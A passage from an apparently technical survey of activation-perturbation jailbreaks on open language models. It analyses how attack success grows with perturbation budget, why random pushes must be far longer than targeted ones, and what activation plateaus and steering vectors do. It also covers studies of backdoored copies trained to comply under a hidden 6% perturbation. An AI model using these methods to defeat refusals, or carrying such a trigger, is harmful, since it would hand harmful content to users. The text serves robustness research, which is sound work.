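success rate at ε = Φ(ln(ε/M) / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses a median of 4% of the norm.

| Budget, as a share of the norm | Success rate, log-spread 0.2 | Success rate, log-spread 1.0 |
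|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 8% |
| 2% | 0% | 24% |
| 3% | 8% | 39% |
| 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 6% | 98% | 66% |
| 12% | 100% | 86% |

With a log-spread of 0.2, about two thirds of the radii lie between 3.3% and 4.9% of the norm, so doubling the budget from 3% to 6% breaks almost all the refusals. With a log-spread of 1.0, about two thirds of them lie between 1.5% and 11%, and the same doubling raises the jailbreak success rate by only 27 percentage points.

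If the two columns are two models, the first looks far more robust than the second at 3% but far less robust at 6%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, for any two sets of budgets that don't overlap, some classifier is more robust than another throughout the first set but less robust throughout the second.

A large rise in success between two distant budgets is weak evidence that radii are similar. For example, Jiang and colleagues increase the budget fivefold between their two larger L-infinity settings. If the median radius lay midway between those settings on a logarithmic scale, success would rise from 21% to 79% even with a log-spread of 1.0.

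*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that attacks designed to find the smallest successful perturbation only estimate the curve. They can overestimate the critical radius but not underestimate it, so the measured curve lies on or below the true one. If the search overestimates every radius by the same factor, the curve shifts to larger budgets but keeps its shape on a logarithmic scale. If the error varies randomly between prompts, the curve flattens, which could hide a jump.

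### The critical radius in a linear approximation

A prompt's critical radius depends on how firmly the model refuses and on how quickly a perturbation can weaken the refusal. Let the refusal margin m be the log-odds that the model refuses rather than complies. A margin of 6 means odds of about 400 to 1, and at a margin of 0 the two are equally likely. For a small perturbation δ,

margin at h + δ ≈ m + g · δ,

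where g is now the gradient of the margin at h. The best push lowers the margin by ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit and by ε‖g‖₁ under an L-infinity limit, where the L1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates. Setting the margin to zero gives the critical radius under each norm:

r₂ = m / ‖g‖₂ and r∞ = m / ‖g‖₁.

Göpfert and colleagues derive the same distances for linear classifiers. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack on image classifiers, uses the L2 version to search for small perturbations. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the classifier were linear, recalculates the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

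In the illustrative model with d = 3,072 and hidden states of length 50, a margin of 6 and a gradient g of length 3 give an L2 radius of 2.0, or 4% of the hidden state's norm. If the coordinates of g follow a bell curve, ‖g‖₁ is about 133 and the L-infinity radius is 0.045. When the attacker perturbs every token under a per-token L2 limit, the radius is the margin divided by the sum of the tokens' gradient lengths, so it shrinks as more tokens influence the refusal.

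Prompts have similar radii when the ratio of margin to gradient length is similar across them. Safety training might cause this if it strengthens each refusal up to some level of confidence and then has little left to correct, but this is a guess.

The choice of norm can also change how steeply attack success rises with the budget. For a single linear classifier, switching norms only stretches or compresses the budget axis. For a curved boundary, Göpfert and colleagues constructed points that are all at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary but at various L-infinity distances. Attack success on these points jumps at a budget of 1 under L2 but climbs in steps under L-infinity. Something similar could happen with refusals if the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates for some prompts and spread across many for others.

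### Why a random push must be much longer

The same approximation predicts how a matched random control should behave. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. A random push of length t lowers the margin by about

t‖g‖₂ · z/√d,

where z is roughly a standard normal variable that measures how lucky the draw is. Setting this equal to m gives the length that a random push needs:

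t = r₂ · √d / z.

With d = 3,072, √d is about 55. If a targeted push of 2% of the norm is enough to jailbreak a prompt, a random push with z = 1 must be about 110% of the norm, and 16% of draws have a z at least that high. A random push with z = 2 only needs to be 55% of the norm, but just 2.3% of draws have a z of 2 or more. Half of all draws have a negative z and strengthen the refusal.

At a budget of 6%, the same prompt would need a z of about 18, which fewer than one draw in 10^70 would reach. A random control that fails at 6% while the attack succeeds is therefore expected from high-dimensional geometry, even without activation plateaus. The control still shows that not every disturbance of that size breaks the refusal.

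*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved the √d scaling for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended it to other kinds of noise, including uniform draws from an L-infinity hypercube. If the gradient's coordinates follow a bell curve, the approximation gives a factor of about 1.4√d/z in L-infinity size for these uniform draws.

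*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) covers curved boundaries and attackers who control only part of the perturbation's direction. An attacker who finds the best push within a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space needs about √(d/k) times the critical radius. With 31 of 3,072 dimensions, the factor is about 10, so the prompt that can be jailbroken with a targeted 2% push would need a push of about 20% within the subspace. An attack limited to 1% of the dimensions can therefore still be much stronger than a random control.

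The approximation becomes inaccurate for long pushes. A perpendicular push 110% as long as the hidden state turns it by 48 degrees, and the gradient at the starting point is unreliable that far away. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues holds only if the boundary is very flat. For a single random direction with d = 3,072, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the critical radius. They found that the theorem's predictions matched image classifiers well, but refusal boundaries may be far more curved.

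Normalisation also limits the effect of a large perturbation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that when a fixed direction is added to every token with increasing strength, the next-token probabilities converge to values that don't depend on the prompt. A very large perturbation may therefore make the model produce nonsense before it complies. In the random-noise attack by Dubey and colleagues, degenerate answers became more common as the noise grew.

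The number of draws that attack needs also varies widely between prompts. Repeated random draws soon jailbroke GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini on nearly every prompt, but a handful of prompts took much longer on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The formula suggests that this is because moderate differences in critical radius can look like very large differences in robustness to random noise. With pushes of a fixed length, a prompt on which the attack succeeds at z = 1 takes about 6 draws on average, while one with three times the critical radius needs z = 3 and takes about 740.

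### Activation plateaus

The linear approximation also fails if the model hardly responds to small perturbations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported this behaviour in GPT-2 small. In ten-token texts, they rotated the last token's hidden state at an early layer in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau was absent for artificial hidden states drawn from a normal distribution.

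A 40-degree rotation moves the hidden state by 68% of its length, but a targeted push of that size isn't necessarily harmless. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so in the linear approximation a random push of 68% at z = 1 is only as effective as a targeted push of 2.5%. Comparing real and artificial states is more informative because both have the same number of dimensions.

Heimersheim and Mendel attributed the plateaus to error correction, in which later layers suppress small disturbances. A commenter replied that similar results should appear in any model that predicts well and represents concepts as directions. Heimersheim accepted that the original theory might be wrong but still thought some form of error correction was needed.

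They also reported that pushing a hidden state h towards another real state changed the output sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from h to another state is that state minus h, so every such push also removed part of h. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated states and repeated the test at layer 6 on about two million tokens. The gap between real and artificial directions almost vanished, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the earlier result.

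The initial plateau remained after the correction. Lee and Heimersheim also found that random directions with the same covariance as real hidden states changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Uniformly random directions are therefore a rather weak control, even when their length matches the attack's.

The success curve depends on how much the plateau's width varies. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed 1,000 hidden states towards other real states in steps of 0.5, where a typical state has a norm of 56. The final layer's hidden state changed fastest after an average of 41.1 steps, or 37% of the norm, with a standard deviation of 10.4 steps.

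A standard deviation of a quarter of the mean corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25 in the log of the radius. If critical radii for refusal had that spread and a median of 4%, success would rise from 12% at a 3% budget to 95% at 6%. The measured spread may not apply to refusal, because it describes untargeted pushes in a small model and came partly from differences in how far away the target states were. It does show that unrelated texts can have similar critical radii.

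### Stable regions in larger models

If plateaus surround real hidden states, a path from one state to another should cross a boundary. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

1. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer.
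2. They moved the first prompt's hidden state to the second's along a straight line, at 50 evenly spaced points.
3. At each point, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final hidden state had moved from its original value.

In trained models, the output typically changed little at first, jumped near the middle of the path, and then changed little again. In models with random weights, the change was almost linear. The jump was sharper later in training and in larger models. The curves for three pairs of similar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B were close to linear. Janiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two prompts in each pair lie in the same stable region. They also saw jumps in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

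The distance from the starting point to these boundaries is large compared with the budgets in refusal tests. By Schulte and Rügamer's figures, unrelated passages are 63% to 126% of the norm apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be roughly 30% to 60% of the norm away. Those figures come from different models, but the estimated range includes the 37% in GPT-2 small.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced where the plateaus arise by taking pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moving that token's hidden state from one version to the other. The plateaus became flatter and the boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the feed-forward blocks' output constant eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention blocks' output constant had little effect. The feed-forward blocks were most sensitive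 to changes in their inputs at the boundaries. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them.

The layer an attacker perturbs should affect how abruptly the output changes. A perturbation at an early layer passes through more feed-forward blocks than a late one, and each block can flatten the plateau further, so the response to a late perturbation should be more gradual. Janiak and colleagues found this in Qwen2-1.5B, where the curves were smoother after layer 7 than after layer 1 but still had a clear jump.

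### Are some directions special?

An attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, so it matters whether plateaus are narrower in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested 33 directions that represent concepts, such as gender, languages and programming languages, and formed 318 pairs from them. They obtained the gender direction, for example, by averaging the differences between the hidden states of matched sentences about men and women.

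They rotated the last token's hidden state at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards one direction, towards the other, and towards mixtures of the two. The plateau-breaking angle was the smallest rotation at which the second-to-last layer's response exceeded a threshold, based on the median of 30 short texts. They then fitted an exponent p to the angles. If two directions break the plateau at the same perpendicular size a, an equal mixture breaks it at

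a × 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2, the mixture leaves the plateau at the same length as the pure directions, so only length matters. When p is above 2, the mixture has to be longer than the pure directions to leave the plateau, which suggests that the model responds to concept directions in particular.

| Type of direction | Median p |
|---|---|
| Concept directions from matched prompts | 2.30 |
| Directions found by maximising the model's response | 2.16 |
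| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Main directions of variation in hidden states | 1.97 |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.02 |
| Uniformly random directions | 2.02 |

The concept directions also gave exponents above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and imperfect directions lowered it. The values for language models may therefore be underestimates.

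The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.30, an equal mixture of two directions has to be only about 5% longer than a pure one. If the same rule held for an equal mixture of 3,072 directions, the push would have to be 1.7 times as long, compared with 55 times under the linear approximation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the plateaus might come from some kind of learned robustness other than error correction.

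### From next-token outputs to refusals

The plateau experiments measured changes in next-token probabilities or late hidden states, not whether the model refused. They mostly perturbed one token of a short, ordinary text at an early layer, in a direction chosen without reference to refusal. In a refusal test, an optimiser often perturbs every token of a harmful request, at a middle layer of a chat model, in whatever direction weakens the refusal most. The idea that a refusal sits on a plateau of its own is therefore only an inference.

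If a 6% perturbation breaks a refusal, the optimiser may have found a direction in which the plateau is much narrower than the 37% that Giglemiani and colleagues measured. Or refusal may turn into compliance with a much smaller change in the late layers than the jumps in these experiments. Measuring only whether the model refuses can't distinguish between these explanations.

Steering experiments come closer to testing behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with statements typical of certain personas, such as a psychopath. They added a persona direction at different strengths and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. The log-odds of that answer changed roughly linearly with strength over a moderate range, so the probability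 followed an S-shaped curve. Their formula predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98, but it failed at large strengths.

If refusals behave in the same way, the probability of compliance at x times the critical radius is

1 / (1 + e^(m(1 − x))).

With a margin of 6, compliance rises from 5% at half the critical radius to 95% at 1.5 times that radius. With a margin of 20, it rises from 0.005% to 99.995% over the same range. A very confident refusal can therefore fail abruptly relative to its critical radius, even without a plateau. However, Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over many questions, and such averages can follow an S-shaped curve just because the questions switch at different strengths.

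Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly S-shaped curves for traits such as joy and evil when a judge model scored sampled answers. They also explain that sampling can make a gradual change look abrupt, because the probability of the relevant words may rise by a large factor while remaining too low for any of them to appear in a sample. For example, if the probability of compliance rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, an experimenter who samples 32 answers will probably see no compliance in either case.

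*Furina* (2026) also reports that as prompts change, the model passes through an "instability band" where it sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, rather than switching at one sharp boundary. This evidence comes from prompts rather than perturbations, but it suggests that a critical radius is better defined as the perturbation size at which the probability of compliance reaches a stated level, such as 50%.

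Generation can then turn a small change in probability into a completely different answer. Suppose the model always picks the most likely next token, and a perturbation lowers the probability of a refusing first token from 51% to 49% and raises that of a compliant one from 49% to 51%. The answer now begins with compliance, and because the model continues from that token, further compliance becomes more likely. Sheshadri and colleagues exploited the same effect in the attack where they wrote the opening of the answer themselves.

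*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes a similar effect over whole conversations. Its most effective attack moved the final-layer hidden states into a region associated with compliance in one large step, and the model's own compliant replies then helped keep them there. Under weaker attacks, the hidden states stayed near the region's boundary and the model kept refusing. The regions were identified in two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so they are poor evidence of how sharp the boundary is. A compliant opening also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the model can still refuse later in the reply.

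The scoring rule can make the curve even steeper. Dubey and colleagues run each request 20 times. If one harmful answer is enough to count as a success, a 0.5% chance of harm per answer gives a 10% chance of success, 3.4% gives 50%, and 14% gives 95%. The measured critical radius is then smaller than it would be with one answer per prompt.

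## What do experiments find as the budget grows?

Researchers have attacked activations with perturbations from under 1% of the activation norm up to 200%, but few studies test more than a few sizes. The audit by Jiang and colleagues concentrates on small perturbations, while Gu and colleagues use perturbations with the same norm as the hidden state. Their success rates are very different, but the experiments also differ in ways other than perturbation size.

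### Attacks at 6% of the norm

Jiang and colleagues audited Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, along with a copy of each. They trained the copies to refuse in ordinary use but comply when a fixed perturbation of 6% of the activation norm was present at the middle layer. Ordinary tests did not expose the change. On 60 direct harmful requests, the three originals complied 0%, 2% and 13% of the time, and the copies 0%, 0% and 5%. A classifier that separated refusals from compliant answers using the models' hidden states worked equally well on originals and copies.

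They then ran 16 steps of PGD at the middle layer with an L2 budget of 6%, without giving the optimiser the direction used in training. The table shows success rates on 100 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Original, targeted | Original, random | Altered, targeted | Altered, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 5% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 12% | 82% | 7% |

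The gaps between originals and copies are far too large to be due to chance. But on the original Gemma and Llama models, the targeted attack broke only two and four more requests, respectively, than random noise did, which could easily be due to chance. The original Qwen model was much weaker. It scored 12% under random noise and 13% with no perturbation, so nearly all of the damage from the targeted attack came from the choice of direction.

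Low rates under random pushes are expected, since a random push usually has to be many times longer than a targeted one, but they do show that the copies are not fragile in every direction. The copies were also weaker in other tests, which have no activation budget. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful answers and checked every five steps, all three copies reached 80% compliance by step 5, while the originals took 10, 17 and 25 steps on average. An attack that optimises text in the prompt succeeded on 52% of 25 requests with the Llama copy and 16% with the original.

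### Pushing along one fixed direction

The 6% attack tests each model at only one budget. To test more budgets, Jiang and colleagues pushed the hidden states along a fixed direction, from the average state of the original model towards that of a version trained to be harmful. They used strengths of 3%, 6%, 12% and 24% of the norm on 24 requests.

The most dramatic result came from the altered Gemma model, where a 6% push at the middle layer raised compliance from zero to 96% (23 of 24 requests). A push of that strength had no effect at any other layer. But this model had been trained to comply with a 6% push at exactly that layer, so the jump is weak evidence of where an ordinary model's refusals would fail.

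The altered Llama model already complied with 75% of requests at a 3% push, the smallest tested, and with 83% at 6%, so most of the rise in its compliance happened below 3%. Jiang and colleagues describe Llama's response as early, which suggests that Gemma's compliance was much lower at 3%. If it was close to zero, Gemma's critical radii would have a log-spread of about 0.2 or less, as in the steep example in the previous section. Gemma's results at 0% and 6% alone can't establish this, because they would fit equally well if the radii had a median of 1% and a log-spread of 1.0.

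The original Gemma and Llama models' compliance stayed at or below 8% at every layer and strength, even with a 24% push. The original Qwen model reached at most 21% at a 6% push. The direction may be a poor one for the original models, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness than a failed search over all directions would be.

Random directions had no effect on the altered Gemma and Llama models at any strength. On the altered Qwen model, random pushes with strengths up to 12% produced compliance of at most 12%, but compliance reached 92% at a strength of 24%. The linear approximation does not easily explain this result, because it predicts that with 2,048 coordinates, a typical random push of 24% that helps would have only as much effect as a targeted push of about 0.5%.

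Luck is a possible explanation, because Jiang and colleagues drew one random direction per layer and used it for every request. However, compliance rose at several middle layers, each with its own draw. The push may also have been larger than the nominal 24%. Suppose the average norm was taken over a 50-token prompt whose first token had a norm 100 times that of the others. The average would then be about three times the ordinary norm, and the push would be about 72% of an ordinary token's norm. It is also possible that a large enough push in almost any direction stops the copy from refusing. Testing the same directions at several strengths between 12% and 24%, on both the copy and the original, would help distinguish these explanations.

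### The Latent Vulnerability Score

For the L-infinity attacks, Jiang and colleagues summarise the damage with the Latent Vulnerability Score:

LVS(x) = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖₂) + 0.0001)

Here S is a reward model's harmlessness score, y is the model's ordinary answer to prompt x, and y′ is its answer under the perturbation δ. A model's score is the median over 24 requests. With a budget of 0.1% of the largest coordinate at the middle layer, the original Gemma model scored 0.22 and the copy scored 0.56. The corresponding scores were 0.23 and 0.71 for Llama, and 0.08 and 0.22 for Qwen. In a request-by-request comparison of original and copy, the difference was clear for Gemma and Llama but could have been zero for Qwen.

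The score is meant to measure damage per unit of perturbation, but it also depends on prompt length and the scale of the activations. ‖δ‖₂ grows with the number of tokens, so longer prompts tend to score lower. The scale of the activations matters much more. If harmlessness falls by 2 under a perturbation with a total norm of 28, the score is 0.59. Rescaling the model so that its hidden states are a hundredth as long reduces the norm of an equivalent perturbation to 0.28 and raises the score to 8.1, although the model gives the same answers as before.

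This probably explains the high scores at the embedding layer, where vectors are often short. The altered Llama model scored 25.4 there and the altered Qwen model 20.5, while Gemma stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues treat these peaks as an artefact of embedding scale.

The score can also fall as an attack gets stronger. In the example above, if the answer is already as harmful as it can be, a budget five times as large raises the norm from 28 to 140 and lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.40. The median also hides damage, because the score for the whole set is zero whenever more than half of the answers lose no harmlessness. A plot of this score against the budget therefore isn't a success curve, and a drop at a larger budget doesn't mean the model has become safer.

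The HarmBench classifier gives a more direct check. For the altered models, the median success rates were 79% for targeted attacks and 0% for random ones on Gemma, 46% and 13% on Llama, and 25% and 17% on Qwen. Jiang and colleagues ran this sweep at 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the largest coordinate, and found that vulnerability was concentrated in the middle layers at the two smaller budgets and more spread out at 0.5%. Three budgets are enough to show that trend but not the shape of a transition. If the largest coordinate was a massive activation, the 0.5% budget may have been large enough to overwrite ordinary tokens.

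### Five released models

The altered copies show that a model can appear safe while being fragile inside. To see whether ordinary training produces such models, Jiang and colleagues applied the same protocol to five released models, using 60 harmful requests. These models have no harmful version from which to derive a steering direction, so the steering test pushed activations in the direction from the average state for harmful requests to the average for harmless ones. Llama-3-8B-RR is a version of Llama 3 trained to resist attacks on its activations, and Dolphin is one with most of its refusals trained away.

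| Model | No perturbation | PGD | Random control for PGD | Steering at 6% | Random control for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Targeted and random pushes gave clearly different results only for steering on Qwen2.5-7B. At 6%, the targeted push broke 16 requests, including all 8 that the random push broke. At 12%, it again broke every request that the random push broke, plus 11 others. Choosing the direction therefore seems to add more damage at 12% than at 6%, but the difference is only three requests.

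For the other three aligned models, the results suggest, but don't prove, that most refusals survive these attacks. Zero successes in sixty requests are consistent with a true success rate of about 6%, and PGD may have missed vectors that would have worked. On Llama-3-8B, the targeted attack did no better than its random control, so a run with a much larger budget would help check whether the search works at all.

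### Perturbations as long as the hidden state

Gu and colleagues found far higher success rates. They attacked twelve open models with the first 100 requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. For each request, they perturbed each layer separately, which produced 43,200 answers in all. At each generation step, they perturbed the hidden state used to predict the next token with a vector of the same norm as that state.

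The table gives two measures for four of the models. The peak is the success rate at the most vulnerable layer. The any-layer rate is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds at one or more layers.

| Model | Random, peak | Gradient, peak | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
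| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |

The any-layer rate makes an attack look much stronger because it gives the attacker one try per layer. If each try on the 28-layer Qwen model had an independent 10% chance of success, the any-layer rate would be 1 − 0.9²⁸, or 95%. The tries are not independent, since the same requests tend to fail at several layers, but the inflation is still large.

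The peak rate is also somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If all 28 layers had a true rate of 40%, the highest of 28 independent measurements on 100 requests each would be about 50%. The random draws add more noise. With three random seeds, the peak for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65%. The gradient-based result of 82% is still higher than all three, but the advantage of choosing the direction may be much smaller than the 41 points in the table.

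It is also unclear what the gradient contributes at this size. The published formula adds the gradient of the loss on a harmful opening. A small push in that direction would make the opening less likely, so either the formula is missing a minus sign or a push this large works through something other than the local gradient. Pushes computed from the text of a refusal had peak rates of 28% on the Qwen model and 49% on the Llama model, not far from the rates for random noise.

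Gu and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation in only one experiment. They scaled a gradient-based and a random perturbation from zero to full length, testing 50 sizes of each, and found that the loss changed more sharply with the gradient-based one. The experiment used 20 samples on a base model and measured loss, not compliance, so it can't show where refusals fail.

Both success measures also rose as the models generated longer answers, with a new perturbation at every step. A limit on each token's perturbation therefore fixes the strength of this attack only if the experimenter also fixes the length of the answer.

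To defend against the attack, Gu and colleagues trained models for 20 steps with random perturbations of the same size at vulnerable layers. The success rate at and around the peak layer fell from 29% to 9% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not test other sizes, so it isn't known whether the training changed the critical radius or only helped at the size used in training.

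### Random pushes from 25% to 200%

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*The Rogue Scalpel*, 2025) tested random perturbations from 25% to 200% of the average activation norm, in steps of 25 percentage points. They added each vector to the activations at every prompt and answer token except special tokens. The full sweep used one harmful request and 1,000 random directions.

On Falcon3-7B, the attack's success rate peaked at 3% when the perturbation was 75% of the activation norm, then fell as the answers became incoherent. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 18% at 200% of the norm, the largest size tested. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so the measured success rate could fall even though the model had stopped refusing. A larger budget can't lower the true success rate, because a budget allows every perturbation up to a given size. These experiments used only perturbations of exactly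 the stated size, so their success rate could fall as the size grew.

They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Llama's accuracy fell by less than one point at a push of 75%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B lost little accuracy at pushes up to 50%. A perpendicular push of 75% turns the hidden state by about 37 degrees, slightly less than the roughly 40 degrees where the plateau in GPT-2 small ended. The two experiments measure different things, but both suggest that models can tolerate surprisingly large random pushes.

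At these moderate sizes, Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 random directions on each of 100 requests. The average success rate was 4.6% for Llama at 75% and 3.8% for Qwen at 50%, compared with zero without steering. On Llama, the rate ranged from 0.1% for requests in two categories to 13% for requests about fraud.

These averages can give a misleading impression of how many directions are dangerous. In a related test with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding interpretable features in activations, 817 of 1,000 directions broke at least one of the 100 requests. With that many tries, even a low success rate per request can produce a high count. If each direction had an independent 4.6% chance of breaking each request, 99% of them would break at least one. The any-layer rate also depends on both the number of tries and the chance of success on each.

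Direction still mattered. Korznikov and colleagues took random directions that had each made a model comply with the same harmful request and combined them into one vector. They tested it on the other 99 requests without changing the perturbation size. The attack's success rate on Falcon3-7B rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. Across models, the rate rose about fourfold on average, though it fell on one Qwen model.

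The Llama result allows a rough test of the linear approximation. If 4.6% of random pushes succeed, the weakest successful push has an alignment with the gradient about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. With 4,096 coordinates, one standard deviation is 1/64 of the push's length, so a push of 75% of the state's norm moves the state along the gradient by 0.75 × 1.7/64, or about 2% of the norm. A targeted push of 2% should therefore break a typical refusal. Yet in the audit by Jiang and colleagues, PGD broke only one of 60 refusals by the closely related Llama-3-8B. The gap may arise partly because the estimate treats all requests as equally hard, and because the random pushes had the advantage of perturbing the answer as well as the prompt. It may also mean that long random pushes break refusals in ways the local gradient doesn't predict, or that PGD missed directions that work.

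A curve averaged over random directions will also rise gradually even if every direction has an abrupt threshold, because the thresholds differ. The sweep therefore shows how often random pushes of each size succeed, but not how suddenly a particular refusal fails.

### Does size explain the contrast?

A random perturbation in the study by Gu and colleagues is about 17 times as long as one in the 6% audit, so a higher success rate is expected. If size were the main difference, success rates at intermediate sizes should fall between the two. All three studies tested random perturbations on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, so their results can be compared directly.

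| | Jiang and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, as a share of the norm | 6% | 50% | 100% |
| Layer | Middle | Middle | Most vulnerable of 28 |
| Perturbed tokens | Prompt | Prompt and answer | The latest token at each generation step |
| Requests | 60 from HarmBench | 100 from JailbreakBench | 100 from AdvBench |
| Success without perturbation | 15% | 0% | Very low |
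| Success with random perturbation | 15% | 3.8% | 45% |

The success rates do not rise steadily with perturbation size. At the smallest size, 6%, the 15% success rate comes entirely from requests that the model would answer anyway. After correcting for such requests, the success rate is zero at a size of 6%, about 4% at 50%, and 45% at 100%, but most of the increase between 50% and 100% may have other causes.

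Measured success rates also depend on whether the most vulnerable layer is chosen and on how answers are scored. Gu and colleagues used a judge that agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 answers. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 answers that their judge had marked harmful and found six errors. They also told the judge to treat an agreeable answer with no harmful content as safe. Under that rule, one of Gu and colleagues' printed examples would not count as a success, because it announces a guide but contains no steps.

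Perturbation size probably matters more for the targeted results. On Qwen2.5-7B, PGD succeeded on 23% of requests in the audit, while the gradient-based attack by Gu and colleagues peaked at 74%. But the audit optimised its perturbation of the prompt over many steps, whereas Gu and colleagues took one gradient and perturbed the answer as it was generated. Running either attack at both sizes with the same requests, layer and judge would best isolate the effect of size.

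### When a stronger push does less

Many steering attacks add a vector that represents a concept such as refusal, and some determine its strength automatically. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) distinguishes three approaches: using a constant strength, removing the hidden state's component along the concept direction, and using a linear classifier to set the strength. Removing the component changes the hidden state by its norm times the absolute value of its cosine similarity with the concept direction. If that similarity is 0.3, the change is 30% of the norm.

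When the strength depends on the hidden state, each token can receive a push of a different size, so the attack's success rate doesn't correspond to a single budget. Researchers could recover some of the missing information by recording the length of each push. For each request where the attack succeeds, the length is an upper bound on the critical radius under the same rule for which tokens and layers are perturbed.

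In experiments that test several strengths, success often stops rising as strength increases. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) pushed Gemma-2-2B away from refusal at four strengths on 22 requests. The judged success rate was 23% at a strength of 0.5, 50% at 1.0 and 1.5, and 41% at 2.0. The final drop is two requests, so it could be noise. A simpler score, which counts answers without refusal phrases, gave 64%, 82%, 91% and 77%. Many answers evidently contained no refusal but weren't harmful either.

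*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem when steering two Qwen3 models towards refusal. The refusal rate on unsafe requests peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to nearly zero at higher strengths. The paper attributes this drop to general disruption of the model. Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak would therefore give a near-total success rate at strengths where the model may be unable to answer anything.

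The best evidence of a reversal comes from *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026). For each model, it tested 50 concepts that had been found to suppress refusal, using 18 push strengths on 200 HarmBench requests. For some concepts, the refusal score fell at first and then rose again as the push grew. The paper counted a reversal only when the score rose by a statistically clear amount between neighbouring strengths. Reversals were more common in Llama and Ministral than in Qwen. They may occur because a large push moves the hidden state outside its normal range.

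The best strength also depends on the direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) kept the strength setting fixed and split a steering vector into parts by how sharply the model's output curves along each. The full vector produced complete or partial compliance on 68% of requests to a Qwen model and 33% to a Llama model. Removing the sharp part raised these rates to 80% and 40%. The sharp part alone produced 42% on Qwen, almost all of it incoherent partial answers, and none on Llama. A direction that strongly disturbs the output therefore does not necessarily break refusals.

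Steering vectors made for harmless purposes can also greatly increase attack success. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised attack success from 4% to 42%. Across six models, the change in attack success was correlated with how much the steering vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction. But Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap for the autoencoder directions that produced the most jailbreaks. Overlap with the refusal direction can explain some of the damage, but large perturbations seem to cause it in other ways too.

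### How closely spaced were the budgets?

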